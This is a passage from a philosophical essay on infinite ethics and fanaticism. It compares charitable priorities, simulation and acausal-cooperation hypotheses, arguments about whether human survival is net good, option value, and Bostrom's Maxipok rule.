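*Philanthropy With Infinite Stakes* assumes fanaticism and ranks places to donate. Because plain expected value can't rank infinite prospects, it suggests hyperreal numbers, which extend ordinary arithmetic so that five times an infinite quantity is five times as large. But it does no calculations with them and mostly treats infinity as a very large finite number.

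The ranking, from worst to best, is:

1. Charities that help people now, such as those recommended by GiveWell, an organization that looks for cost-effective giving
2. Charities that spread Christianity
3. Research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale
4. Longtermist work to prevent existential catastrophe and improve the future

Ordinary charity can have infinite value in several ways. A brain might contain infinitely many overlapping parts, each separately conscious. History might repeat forever, so that a person helped once is helped infinitely many times. But these possibilities multiply the value of every good act equally, so a charity that does more good in finite terms is still better.

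Evangelism does better because it aims at heaven directly, though the essay estimates that each dollar adds far less than one person to heaven even if Christianity is certainly true. The essay also warns against giving only to evangelists, because Jesus would be unlikely to approve of someone who ignored the starving. S-risk research comes next because some of the suffering it aims to prevent could be infinite. The essay treats its effectiveness as uncertain, since writing about the horrors of laboratory-made universes, for example, might inspire someone to make one.

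Longtermism ranks highest for two reasons. The first is that the future may contain an enormous or even infinite number of people, all of whom might go to heaven, and that they will know far more than we do about how to produce infinite value. The second is the convergence claim.

The first reason is only a partial reply to the missionary. If everyone goes to heaven, evangelism was never needed, but if only believers do, extra people in the future help only to the extent that they believe. At Kosonen's illustrative rate, $2,000 raises the chance of human survival by 2 in 100 billion. With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, another 10,000 years would add about 1.4 trillion people, so the $2,000 adds about 27 people on average. If a third of them follow the true religion, each extra believer costs about $220. A missionary charity would do better only if it produced lasting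 converts for less than that. If humanity would survive for only another thousand years, each extra believer would cost about $2,200.

In these numbers, a new person in heaven counts the same as a living person who gets there instead of being shut out. Many people would disagree, because someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything. And if the religion condemns unbelievers to eternal torment, the other 18 people would have been better off never existing. Funding conversion therefore makes most sense for a donor who gives priority to people alive today and finds one exclusive religion clearly more likely than its rivals. For a donor who counts future people equally and expects a long future, funding survival can still be the better choice if most of those people will be saved.

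### Conduct inside a simulation

Examining Dai's routes out of a simulation can wait until there is a superintelligence to do it. But whoever runs a simulation can stop it, and what people do now might affect that decision.

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) starts from the principle that people should weigh every world they might be living in by its probability. He uses the reasons people make simulations and tell stories today to guess why our descendants would run simulations. He expects some to be for research, but perhaps the vast majority to be for entertainment.

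He imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, created so that one visitor from the future can attend. The simulation covers only the building and lasts one night. If the visitor wanders into the city, the simulation might erase the other guests and create people on the street instead. A guest who knew this would keep the visitor entertained so that they stay indoors, and wouldn't save for retirement.

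People can't know the details of a simulation they might be in, but Hanson thinks similar advice would apply in many possible simulations. Most of them would be short, so people should live more for today. Distant strangers might be simple programs with no inner life, so people should care less about them. Simulators may like drama and famous people, so it helps to be entertaining, take part in pivotal events and keep celebrities interested. Simulators who enjoy playing God might also reward conduct they consider praiseworthy.

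Some of this advice conflicts. Hanson also says that we should make the world look likely to become rich, because the simulators' own history presumably led to a rich civilization, but a society that lived only for today would look less and less like that history. Similarly, someone who became outrageous to entertain the simulators might spoil a simulation meant to be accurate. Most of his advice also isn't about vast value. By "should" he means what would satisfy ordinary human preferences, such as living longer and being well thought of, and a simulation that ends next week can offer only one more week of those things. Because we have so little evidence about what simulators want, Hanson's arguments give even someone who is fairly confident that we live in a simulation little reason to change her priorities.

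Greene makes a narrower argument about research. Historians with enough computing power could study the causes of the First World War by simulating it many times with slightly different starting conditions. If the people inside one simulation discovered that they were simulated, and this changed the course of their history, the results would be useless for studying the war's causes, so the historians might stop the program.

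An experiment could reveal that we live in a simulation. In 2012, physicists proposed looking for signs of one in the highest-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares such a test to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded, since the player either learns very little or dies before using the answer. A cosmic-ray test that found nothing would also tell us little, because a good enough simulation would leave no trace.

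Greene thinks scientists already accept that nobody should run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us, and he applies this principle to simulation tests. He says that only extraordinary benefits could have justified even a 0.001% chance of disaster at a particle collider. A rough estimate for a simulation test can start from the one in three chance of living in an ancestor simulation that he attributes to Bostrom. If we guess that a test would have a one in a thousand chance of revealing the simulation, and that there is a one in ten chance its operators would then stop it, the test has about a 1 in 30,000 (0.003%) chance of ending our world. At Kosonen's rate, reducing the risk of extinction by the same amount would cost about $3.3 billion.

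That comparison probably exaggerates the loss. Greene also warns that operators might shut down a simulation whose inhabitants start running ancestor simulations of their own, because simulations inside simulations could require unlimited computing power. If so, a simulated civilization would have a limited future anyway, and the test would take away only the time it had left. Everyone alive would still die, but the civilization wouldn't lose the enormous future that makes extinction so much worse.

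*Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) questions whether the operators would stop the program. It calls it odd that beings who can create universes, and who would notice our discovery at once, couldn't react to a warning that a major newspaper published years in advance. They would also have run thousands or millions of other simulations, so they must have seen people look for evidence before. Greene himself allows that some researchers might want to know what happens when people discover the truth. They might lose interest in us if we never looked.

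The case for caution still holds despite these replies, because the benefit of the test is small and postponing it would do almost no harm. Greene points out that his argument doesn't depend on infinite stakes, so the usual objections to Pascal's wager don't apply to it. A funding agency could ask physicists to consider the risk first, without taking money from other work on survival.

### Good deeds repeated in many simulations

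Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, gives a different reason to live for today, based on helping others. If someone has copies in many simulations and they all act alike, whatever she does to help people now also happens many times over. This weakens a natural response to Hanson, which is that we should act as though our world is real because we could then affect an enormous future. Tomasik illustrates that response by quoting a saying that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon. Most people who think so are in mental institutions, but his actions matter a great deal if he is right.

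Suppose the far future of a successful civilization contains 10³⁰ times as much conscious experience as Earth does in the near term. If that civilization uses a millionth of its computing to simulate worlds at our stage of history, there are 10²⁴ simulated Earths for every real one. Helping people this year does good on all of them. Efforts to improve the far future work only on the real Earth, because the simulations end before the far future arrives, but they could affect 10³⁰ times as much experience there, so the advantage of helping the far future falls from a factor of 10³⁰ to a factor of a million.

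Two other factors adjust this figure. Tomasik guesses that the average unit of future experience will be 10,000 times as important to influence, because some of it may be extremely intense and people may be able to control it better. But he also thinks it is a thousand times harder to have a lasting, predictable effect on the far future than on the present. Writing *T* for the first factor, *D* for the second and *F* for the share of computing that goes to worlds like ours, the advantage of the far future is approximately

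*T* × *D* / *F* = 10⁴ × 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁷

The size of the future cancels out of the formula. A future a thousand times as large would make far-future work a thousand times as valuable, but would also contain a thousand times as many simulated Earths. Without the simulations, the advantage would be 10³¹ under the same guesses.

So on Tomasik's rough numbers, working on the far future is still ten million times better than helping people now. Even if civilizations spent all their computing on simulating worlds like ours, *F* would be 1 and work on the far future would still be 10 times better. But if future experience is no more important to influence than experience today, so that *T* is 1, helping people now is better if more than a thousandth of future computing goes to such simulations. Tomasik also says that people who want to prevent extinction may need a smaller discount for difficulty,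 because later generations are less likely to undo humanity's survival than a change in its values. The case for helping people now would then be weaker against preventing extinction than against most other work on the far future.

Tomasik's argument exposes a gap in *Philanthropy With Infinite Stakes*. Possibilities that multiply every good act equally can't change which charity is best, but simulations multiply some acts far more than others. Tomasik considers only a finite part of the universe. An endless computer was supposed to make ordinary charity look insignificant, but if a civilization built one, it could run endless simulations of our time, and these would multiply the good that ordinary charity does.

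### Cooperating with distant strangers

Acausal influence might multiply the effects of what we do now, even if nobody ever runs a simulation. Carlsmith calls some kind of acausal decision theory his "best guess view", and he has heard that an infinitely large cosmos is somewhere between plausible and probable. He therefore thinks there is a substantial chance that everything he does already has infinite influence. A later civilization will be able to make wiser decisions of its own, but it won't be able to change the ones we make now.

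Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends this influence from near-copies to agents with different values. He starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A player who faces an exact copy of herself can expect the copy to do whatever she does, so she should cooperate. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that both evidential decision theory and some versions of causal decision theory support it.

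Suppose half the civilizations in a vast universe want happy lives and the other half want untouched wilderness. Each can produce 100 units of what it wants and nothing of what the others want, or it can build its cities on barren worlds and leave the living ones alone, which produces 70 units of each. Two civilizations with opposite goals together produce 140 units of each if they both compromise, but only 100 of each if they both pursue only their own goals.

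A civilization that wants happy lives can't cause any of this beyond its own region, but its choice may be evidence of what others choose. Say its decision to compromise raises the probability that each like-minded civilization compromises by *a*, and the probability that each wilderness-loving one does by *b*. Every like-minded civilization that compromises produces 30 fewer units of happy life, and every wilderness-loving one produces 70 more. In a universe with many of both, compromise is better if

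70 × *b* > 30 × *a*

so *b* must be more than three-sevenths of *a*. The correlation can be slight, as long as it isn't much weaker with strangers who have different values than with those who share ours. It is hard to know whether human reasoning meets this condition. People's values often shape how they reason, and someone who thinks mainly about how to get more happy lives may have little in common with a lover of wilderness.

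Nobody has to check whether the others keep their side of the bargain. According to *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse wide*, the civilization we help doesn't need to be able to help us. We might help one group while another, which reasons the same way about us, brings about what we value.

Oesterheld advises people today to promote ordinary cooperation, tolerance of different moral views and moral reflection. He also advises them to try to ensure that their descendants take part in the wider cooperation, because smarter descendants will be better at working out what distant agents want. We may be able to get only weak evidence about that now. Most of this fits the advice to grow wiser, but it also favors shifting a little spending from any single moral vision to compromise between people who disagree. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* adds that if the gains are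 vast, aligning AI systems with the views on decision theory that humans would reach after ideal reflection becomes more important.

*Universes can specialize* describes what our descendants might do with this cooperation. Suppose each galaxy in our universe could produce 10 units of happy life or 100 units of diamonds, and the numbers were reversed in another universe. If we wanted happy lives and its inhabitants wanted diamonds, both would get ten times as much by producing what the other wanted. Nothing would travel between the universes. Each civilization would simulate others to learn what they value and which ones cooperate. If enough of them did this, our descendants might fill most of the galaxies they reach with whatever our universe is good at making.

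One commenter on the essay couldn't see how anyone benefits from goods that will never arrive. The essay acknowledges that its argument works only for people who care about what happens in other universes. Another commenter argued that what other universes produce is fixed from our point of view, so making diamonds for them is a pure loss. The reply was that if others can predict how we decide, our choice of how to decide also determines what they predict. That reply depends on an acausal decision theory, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept it. In any case, the simulations require mature technology, so nobody needs to begin trading today.

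### Whether acausal influence adds up to normality

Even if everything people do already has acausal influence, their priorities might not change. Carlsmith considers the possibility that it all "adds up to normality". On this view, a person should make her own surroundings as good as possible, because her near-copies will then do the same for theirs. For example, if saving a life is better than taking a family vacation in one place, it seems better everywhere.

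This is persuasive for near-copies who face the same choice. It also helps with the worry that a single donation to survival will almost certainly achieve nothing. If $2,000 raises a civilization's chance of survival by 2 in 10¹¹, and a trillion near-copies in separate civilizations each donate that amount, about 20 civilizations that would have perished will survive. The chance that none of the donations succeeds is only about 2 in a billion. An evidential decision theorist can therefore see her donation as one of a group that will almost certainly save at least one civilization. But if she made a direct bet instead, her near-copies would too, so she still has to compare how often the two kinds of donation succeed.

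Carlsmith doubts that normality will last once we include agents who differ from us. He expects their decisions to correlate with ours in some cases, and the resulting interactions to "get pretty weird". He also notes that we need a theory of infinite ethics before we can say that improving every neighborhood improves the whole. Oesterheld's argument shows one way normality could fail, because the best act by our own values might be to produce less of what we value here.

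The difference may be very large for a civilization that controls galaxies, but it is small for a donor with $2,000, who has little idea what distant agents want and can't tell how closely their reasoning resembles hers. Research might change that, but this kind of cooperation isn't currently a research priority for the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to its *Overview* of work on the subject.

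### Verdicts

| Hypothesis and proposed action | Does the opportunity expire? | Can people affect it now? | Does it compete with survival spending? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless computation: fund research | Not soon, if humanity survives | Barely | Yes | No change |
| Baby universes: try to make one | Not soon, if humanity survives | Not yet | Yes | No change, unless a breakthrough makes success likely enough |
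| Afterlife: fund conversion | Yes, when each person dies | Yes, if the religion is true | Yes | Changed priorities for donors who put people alive today first and find one exclusive religion clearly likelier than its rivals; otherwise no change |
| Simulation: look for a way out | Perhaps, if it ends early | No known way | Yes | No change |
| Simulation: entertain or please whoever runs it | Perhaps, at any time | Perhaps, but nobody knows what would please them | Slightly | No change |
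| Simulation: postpone tests that might reveal it | Yes, once someone runs the test | Yes | No | Small change |
| Simulation: help people now because copies do the same | Yes | Yes | Yes | No change on Tomasik's estimates; changed priorities if simulations are common and the far future is hard enough to influence |
| Acausal influence: act well because near-copies do | Yes, with each decision | Yes | No | No change |
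| Acausal influence: compromise with other values | Yes, with each decision | Yes, if others reason similarly | Slightly | Small change |
| Acausal influence: trade between universes | Not soon, if humanity survives | No | Not yet | No change |

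## Checking whether survival could make things worse

The convergence claim assumes that a surviving civilization is more likely to produce vast good than vast bad. If that is false, the advice to survive reverses.

Suppose humanity's survival brings a 0.0002 chance of infinite good and a 0.0003 chance of infinite bad, while extinction brings neither. A donor who follows the extended decision rule wants to maximize the chance of infinite good minus the chance of infinite bad. A gift that raises the chance of survival by one in a million lowers that difference by 10⁻¹⁰ (a millionth of 0.0001), so under the rule she shouldn't give. If we swap the two chances, the same gift raises the difference by the same amount, and she should give. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell these two cases apart. Bostrom's example, in which our descendants create infinitely many people, favors survival only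 because he assumed they would use that power for good.

### Suffering in created universes

Anyone who can create infinitely many lives can also create infinitely many miserable ones. Tomasik (2009) worried in *Creating New Universes* that universes made in a laboratory would be full of small wild animals living short, painful lives, and might contain more pain than happiness. He develops the worry in *Lab universes creating infinite suffering*, on his website Reducing Suffering. A laboratory universe could start a chain of eternal inflation, in which expanding space endlessly produces new universes. Random quantum events determine how each one begins. So if a random universe has any chance of containing suffering, the chain will contain an infinite amount of it, including endless repetitions of the worst events in our history.

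By the same reasoning, the chain would also contain infinite happiness. The extended decision rule ignores such mixed outcomes, so Tomasik's case against creating universes relies on other principles, including that happiness for some doesn't justify the torture of others and that creating a life of suffering is worse than failing to create a happy one.

Tomasik also doubts that would-be creators will take the suffering seriously, because most will have lived fairly happy lives. People who have never been tortured or eaten alive may underestimate how bad pain can be. He surveyed about 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and 37 favored creating universes in a laboratory while 62 did not. The survey is too small to reveal much about public opinion, but a single willing group might be enough to create a universe. The physicist Eduardo Guendelman, who works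 on the theory, told the science writer Zeeya Merali that the decision resembles a couple's choice to have a child who will experience both pain and joy. His colleague Nobuyuki Sakai thought society should worry about the ethics eventually, but not while any experiment is still decades away.

Carl Shulman replies that if infinitely many universes exist anyway, there is infinite suffering whatever we do. We could change only its "measure", roughly the share of the whole that it makes up, and creating universes might leave that share the same. Tomasik compares this to adding squares to an infinite checkerboard, which leaves the same checkerboard. But he also imagines a bubble above every whole number, with a second bubble then added above each multiple of 25. There seem to be more bubbles afterwards, and his intuition is that creating universes is more like adding the bubbles.

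If Shulman is right, we lose both the hope of creating vast value in baby universes and the fear of creating vast suffering there. Tomasik partly welcomes this. He would like people who don't share his concern about suffering to accept Shulman's view, because they would then have less reason to make universes.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Some people who hold suffering-focused ethics expect more good than bad and still doubt that survival is worth promoting. On these views, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. In the favorable version of the invented case, survival brings a 0.0003 chance of infinite good and a 0.0002 chance of infinite bad. Someone who counts the bad twice as heavily gets 0.0003 − (2 × 0.0002) = −0.0001, which is negative. The extended decision rule has no such weights, but anyone who thinks suffering matters more would want to add them.

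Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* reaches a similar result without assuming that suffering matters more. He argues that, even if longtermists are right about what is valuable, people should use a decision theory that lets them give extra weight to the worst outcomes. One way to do this is to square the chance of getting the better of two outcomes. If survival has a 60% chance of a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, its expected value is +20. Squaring gives the good future a weight of 36% and the bad one 64%, so survival is worth −28, which is worse than extinction at zero. Pettigrew claims only that such theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction, and his argument depends on the longtermist's values and on judging acts by their consequences.

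### Whether survivors could choose to stop

A natural reply is that humanity should survive for now because survivors can still change their minds, which is impossible after extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if we continue to exist, we can always let ourselves die out later or, more realistically, greatly reduce our numbers. In the unfavorable version of the invented case, this reply succeeds if survivors would prevent more than a third of the infinitely bad outcomes, since the chance of an infinitely bad outcome would then fall below 0.0002.

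A comparison with financial options helps show what the reply assumes. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price, and a put option is the equivalent right to sell. Traders who own an option are "long", and those who have sold one are "short". The table shows what a trader gains or loses on options to buy or sell a house for $300,000, excluding the price of the options themselves.

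| What the house turns out to be worth | Long a call | Short a put | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350,000 | Gains $50,000 by buying | $0, because the owner won't sell for less | Gains $50,000 |
| $250,000 | $0, because she doesn't buy | Loses $50,000, because she must buy | Loses $50,000 |

The call lets her profit if the price rises and walk away if it falls. If she also holds the short put, she can no longer walk away, and her position is the same as if she had already agreed to buy the house.

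*The option value of civilization* (2019), a letter to the economics blog Marginal Revolution from a securities trader who signs as CK, compares civilization to a call option. The future could be enormously valuable, and CK thinks civilization is far more likely to be wiped out than to become monstrously evil, so the worst realistic outcome is worth about zero. CK suggests adding a short put for readers who consider an evil future more likely than CK does. If the call and the put are the same size, we bear the full loss from a bad future and keep the full gain from a good one.

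When the forum user technicalities (2019) shared the letter, a reader called Kit objected that it never explains where the option comes from. A future with more ways to go well than badly isn't an option unless somebody can act on the difference. Kit suggests that the real option, if there is one, is the power of future people to end a bad world. It is like a put that we own, because it lets us get rid of something that has become worse than worthless. But we own it only to the extent that altruists will be in control. Kit's rough formula for the value of survival is

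P(good) × how good × P(continues | good) − P(bad) × how bad × P(continues | bad)

The last factor is the chance that people let the world continue if it is bad. It should be estimated from how often people would stop a bad world, not from how often they could stop the world in general. Suppose that, in the invented case, successors would be able and willing to stop the world in 95% of the good futures but only 5% of the bad ones. They could then stop 41% of all futures, more than the one third required, but they would prevent only 5% of the bad outcomes. The chance of infinite bad would fall from 0.0003 to 0.000285, and survival would still do more harm than good.

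Critics of the option-value reply hold a similar view. In *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, Oswald-Drummond argues that people in a terrible world are very unlikely to have both the power and the will to end it. If they had both, it is hard to see why their world would be so terrible. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, adds that an option is worth a lot only if its holder can use it after learning more. That requires successors who are able and motivated to change course, and such people would probably have made a good future anyway.

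Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept this objection, although they favor reducing the risk of extinction. They focus on whether our descendants should settle other planets, because most future lives would probably be there. Our descendants could decide against settlement for moral reasons only if they had good enough values, understood well enough what settlement would be like, and coordinated well enough to keep every group from leaving. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented figures for the value of settling space.

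| | Successors indifferent to what we value | Successors who share our considered values |
|---|---|---|
| If we would end up with a suffering-focused view | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide not to settle |
| If we would end up with a balanced view | −5 | +100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, settlement is worth −3.75 on average without the option and −1.25 with it. The option removes the loss of 10 but not the loss of 100. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the value of the option at 0.07 in a separate model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

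The objection is strongest where a bad choice is permanent. For example, successors would have to stop every group before it made a baby universe. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, points out that if people settle space before they have reflected together on their values, the distances between settlements could prevent them from coordinating. An endless computer poses less of this problem because whoever controls it could choose to switch it off.

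Still, the objection seems weaker for exotic hypotheses than for ordinary tyranny, because it nearly equates good motives with good outcomes. Kind people who misunderstood infinite ethics could easily create a universe they would later regret, and learning first might prevent that. Lukas Gloor, another critic whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, concedes that the option-value argument has some force, partly because successors might learn things about infinite ethics that change which risks of suffering matter most, and partly because some of those risks would remain even after long reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also find more option value for people who are mainly unsure what is right than for people who fear that their descendants won't care.

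One commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post worries that even after long reflection, humans might accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or believe in severe punishment. The commenter says the option-value argument works best for someone keeping her own options open, and doesn't trust humanity to choose as the commenter would. Rozendal notes that a small group might also misuse the power to stop, ending a future that was going extremely well.

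### Other reasons to think survival would help

Brauner and Grosse-Holz instead argue for survival on the grounds that future people will probably want what we would want on reflection, or else care about things we find neutral. Opposite values seem much less likely, because few of the countless ways to differ from us involve wanting exactly the reverse. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would not particularly dislike happy lives. People who want good things will create them on purpose, whereas most harm will be a side effect, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people to produce far more of something when they are aiming for it.

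This is persuasive for finite stakes but much less so under the extended decision rule, where the size of an infinite outcome doesn't matter. Unintended harm can also be infinite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss "sentient tools", such as digital minds that people create to do work, whose owners may not care how they feel. If these minds ran forever, even slight unhappiness would add up to an infinitely bad outcome. Under the rule, an equal chance of infinitely many blissful minds would only cancel it out.

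If humanity went extinct, another species could evolve on Earth in the hundreds of millions of years it will remain habitable, or aliens could settle the space we would have used. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such a civilization would probably share fewer of our values, which gives even pessimists a reason to prefer human survival. Suppose a pessimist expects humanity to create 4 units of good and 6 of bad, for a total of −2. A replacement that also created 10 units in all, but with half the ratio of good to bad, would create 2.5 units of good and 7.5 of bad, for a total of −5. Human survival would then be less bad than extinction if the chance of a replacement were above 40%. But if the replacement cared mostly about things we find neutral, and created only a tenth as much good and bad, its total would be −0.5. Extinction would then be better by the pessimist's standards, even if a replacement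 were certain. The invented case left out these possibilities because it assumed that extinction brings no chance of infinite good or bad.

Survivors might also relieve suffering that already exists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention two exotic ways to do this: changing things outside our simulation, if we live in one, and cooperating with distant agents. In a deliberately rough estimate, they give a 20% chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about, and assume that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad. They also guess that people will spend 40 times as much on goals like ours as on opposite ones. On these figures, for someone who cares only about suffering, survival prevents about twice as much suffering as it creates. If the 20% chance were instead below about 10%, survival would create more suffering than it prevented.

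Baby universes are a discouraging example. Survivors could help most by slowing the natural formation of universes, but Tomasik has never seen anyone propose a way to do this. He also expects most civilizations to prefer more universes, and thinks that a process nobody has optimized is probably easier to speed up than to slow down.

Work to prevent extinction also has more ordinary benefits, which may be easier to count on. Most disasters that could cause extinction, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people and leave a damaged civilization than to kill everyone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz fear that the survivors would have worse values and develop dangerous technology less carefully. They roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes adds about half as much long-term benefit as preventing extinction. Many of the same projects also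 encourage countries to cooperate, which makes arms races less likely. These benefits matter even to people who fear what a surviving civilization might do, because humanity will probably survive whether or not they help.

### What optimists and pessimists can both support

Oswald-Drummond wants people to put some effort into improving the future humanity will have if it survives. He doesn't conclude that anyone should try to make extinction more likely. David Pearce, a philosopher sympathetic to suffering-focused ethics, likewise sees no ethical point in contemplating the destruction of civilization, because only humans or their successors could ever end the cruelties of nature. Optimists also have good reason to support work on what survivors would do, because in their version of the invented case, survival still carries a 0.0002 chance of infinite bad.

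To compare such work with paying for survival, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. A gift that lowers the chance of infinite bad, given survival, by 1.25 in 10 billion then raises the difference between the chances of infinite good and infinite bad by 10⁻¹⁰, in both the favorable and unfavorable cases. The one-in-a-million gift to survival raises the difference by the same amount in the favorable case but lowers it by that amount in the unfavorable one. A donor who finds the two cases equally likely would therefore gain nothing on average by paying for survival, but would still get the full benefit of the gift that improves the future.

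It may be harder to find a project that has this effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing a particular disaster this century is easier than reliably improving events millions of years away. Today's values may not last, and a donor might never learn whether her money made any difference. A participant in the *Existential Choices Symposium* is more hopeful, because work on AI takeover once seemed just as speculative and had almost no way to use money or people. They had been skeptical of that field too, until years of research and new organizations made it practical.

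Preventing extinction and improving the future also overlap. In a *Discussion Thread* (2025) on which to prioritize, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that much of what people do affects both. He sees work on existential risk from AI as almost entirely about increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think promoting peace and global coordination, which also reduces the risk of extinction, may be among the most promising ways to improve the future.

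People with suffering-focused views still disagree about projects that do little except keep humanity alive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Gloor, who calls most of these projects unpromising for people who share his priorities, and Tomasik, who says he no longer supports work on existential risks other than AI. A donor who shares their doubts can still fund research on preventing the worst outcomes, or efforts to get future people to care about every mind they create. An optimist can fund these too, because she would also want the minds in an endless computer to be happy.

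## When survival, open options and wisdom conflict

A policy that helps humanity survive may close off options or make people less wise. A world government might prevent wars by silencing its critics. Settlements on distant planets would protect humanity from a disaster on Earth, but the settlers might soon be too far apart to agree on anything. A free and quarrelsome society may learn more than a cautious one but also be more likely to destroy itself.

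Suppose a government must choose one of these invented policies.

| Policy | Chance that humanity survives | Chance that survivors are wise | Chance of wise survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Allow more freedom and debate, at some risk | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Impose strict control | 0.95 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |

If only wise successors can obtain the vast payoff, a policy of freedom and debate is best, even though it makes humanity four times as likely to die out as strict control does. If any survivors could obtain the payoff, strict control is best, because only the chance of survival matters.

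Many cases lie between these extremes. Write *s* for the chance of survival and *w* for the chance that survivors are wise. Let *u* be the chance that unwise survivors obtain the payoff, as a fraction of the chance that wise ones would. The value of a policy is then proportional to

*s* × (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *u*)

Freedom and debate is best if *u* is below about 0.58, carrying on as now is best in the narrow range from there to about 0.73, and strict control is best above that. If unwise survivors would do more harm than good, *u* is negative and freedom and debate has a larger lead.

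The size of *u* depends on the hypothesis. Cooperation with distant agents requires difficult philosophy, so an unwise civilization would probably miss most of the gains. Running a computer forever might be mostly an engineering problem, which an unwise civilization could solve. But it would still have to choose which minds to run and might choose badly, so *u* could be well below 1 in that case too.

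### The case for a stable tyranny

A reader of an essay defending fanaticism objected that a fanatic should back a stable totalitarian society if it offered a slightly better chance of infinite value. It easily could. Suppose a free society has a 60% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 20% chance of producing infinite good, for an overall chance of 12%. A tyranny has a 95% chance of surviving and then a 13% chance of producing infinite good, for an overall chance of 12.35%. If neither could produce infinite harm, someone who follows the extended decision rule must choose the tyranny, because the misery of its subjects is finite and would matter only if the chances of infinite good were tied.

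A fanatic can answer that tyrannies are bad at finding the truth. Their rulers punish people who point out mistakes, so a false belief may last as long as the regime. This is persuasive about most tyrannies in history, but the reader also suggested a stranger regime. It would fill the universe with computers that look for the best way to produce infinite value under every conceivable theory of metaphysics. Nobody would act until the universe could no longer power the computers. On this view, a fanatic should want an AI that is itself fanatical rather than one that shares ordinary human values.

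The essay's author replied that people should be uncertain about ethics and should therefore want an AI to reflect. That is a good reason not to build a regime around fanaticism, since the regime would continue even if fanaticism were false. But the reply won't persuade a convinced fanatic who thinks the regime would reflect well enough. Such a person would value freedom only while it improved the odds.

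So the objection shows that fanaticism doesn't correctly explain why tyranny is wrong. It is a much weaker guide to what a fanatic should do today, because nobody has good evidence that any actual tyranny would have better odds than a free society. A free society that later found such evidence could still change course, whereas a tyranny built to last might be impossible to remove. But extinction is also irreversible, so this reply fails if a free society would be very unlikely to survive.

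### Maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, called Maxipok, that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organization Forethought, argues against the rule with a hypothetical example in which small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. The world government would cut the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to zero. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times.

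Suppose that without a world government, the future is worth 100 if humanity survives, but there is a 1% risk of extinction. Its expected value is then 99. A world government would remove that risk but reduce the future's value to 95. Someone who follows Maxipok would choose the world government anyway, because losing 5% of the future's value isn't an existential catastrophe.

The article splits the effect of any action into two parts. Write *P*₀ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe if someone wastes the resources at hand, and *K*₀ for the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. *P*₁ and *K*₁ are the same quantities if they take the action. The gain from acting is

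(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term comes from changing the risk of catastrophe, and the second from changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe happens. For the world government, the terms are +1 and −5, so forming it causes a net loss of 4. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only the first term.

Maxipok leads to a better choice among the three invented policies if we apply Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which covers more than extinction. It includes cases like one in *Beyond Existential Risk*, where a superintelligent AI takes over, creates a nearly worthless future and conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. Similarly, if unwise survivors permanently miss a payoff worth more than everything else, that counts as a catastrophe even though they survive. Following maxipok then means choosing freedom and debate, the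 policy with the greatest chance of producing wise survivors. Someone who confused existential catastrophe with extinction would choose strict control instead.

Bostrom said the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. The article calls this condition Dichotomy and defines it precisely. It requires that futures cluster around two values, one near zero and one very high, with little probability between them, and that nothing we do can move the future outside those clusters. Keeping the future out of the lower cluster then matters far more than any improvement within a cluster.

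One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization would eventually become an excellent one. People might use their enormous wealth to satisfy their own wants, then spend nearly all the rest on doing good. But the article points out that some people might want to collect galaxies or build endless temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it.

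Another argument relies on a cap on how good a future can be. If the cap is low, many pleasant futures will be close to it. But it must not be so low that the world has already reached it, since there would then be little left to gain by surviving. A cap on goodness also doesn't limit badness. A universe full of suffering seems worse if it is ten times as large, so bad futures could still vary widely in value instead of clustering near zero.

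The best use of resources may also be vastly better than almost any other. The article calls this hypothetical best use "valorium". If ordinary good uses produce less than a thousandth as much value, then any future without valorium is nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence is mixed, and the article is agnostic on the question. It cites Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. But with light, sound and weight, each doubling of the stimulus often adds about the same amount to the sensation, and there is some sign that pleasure works the same way.

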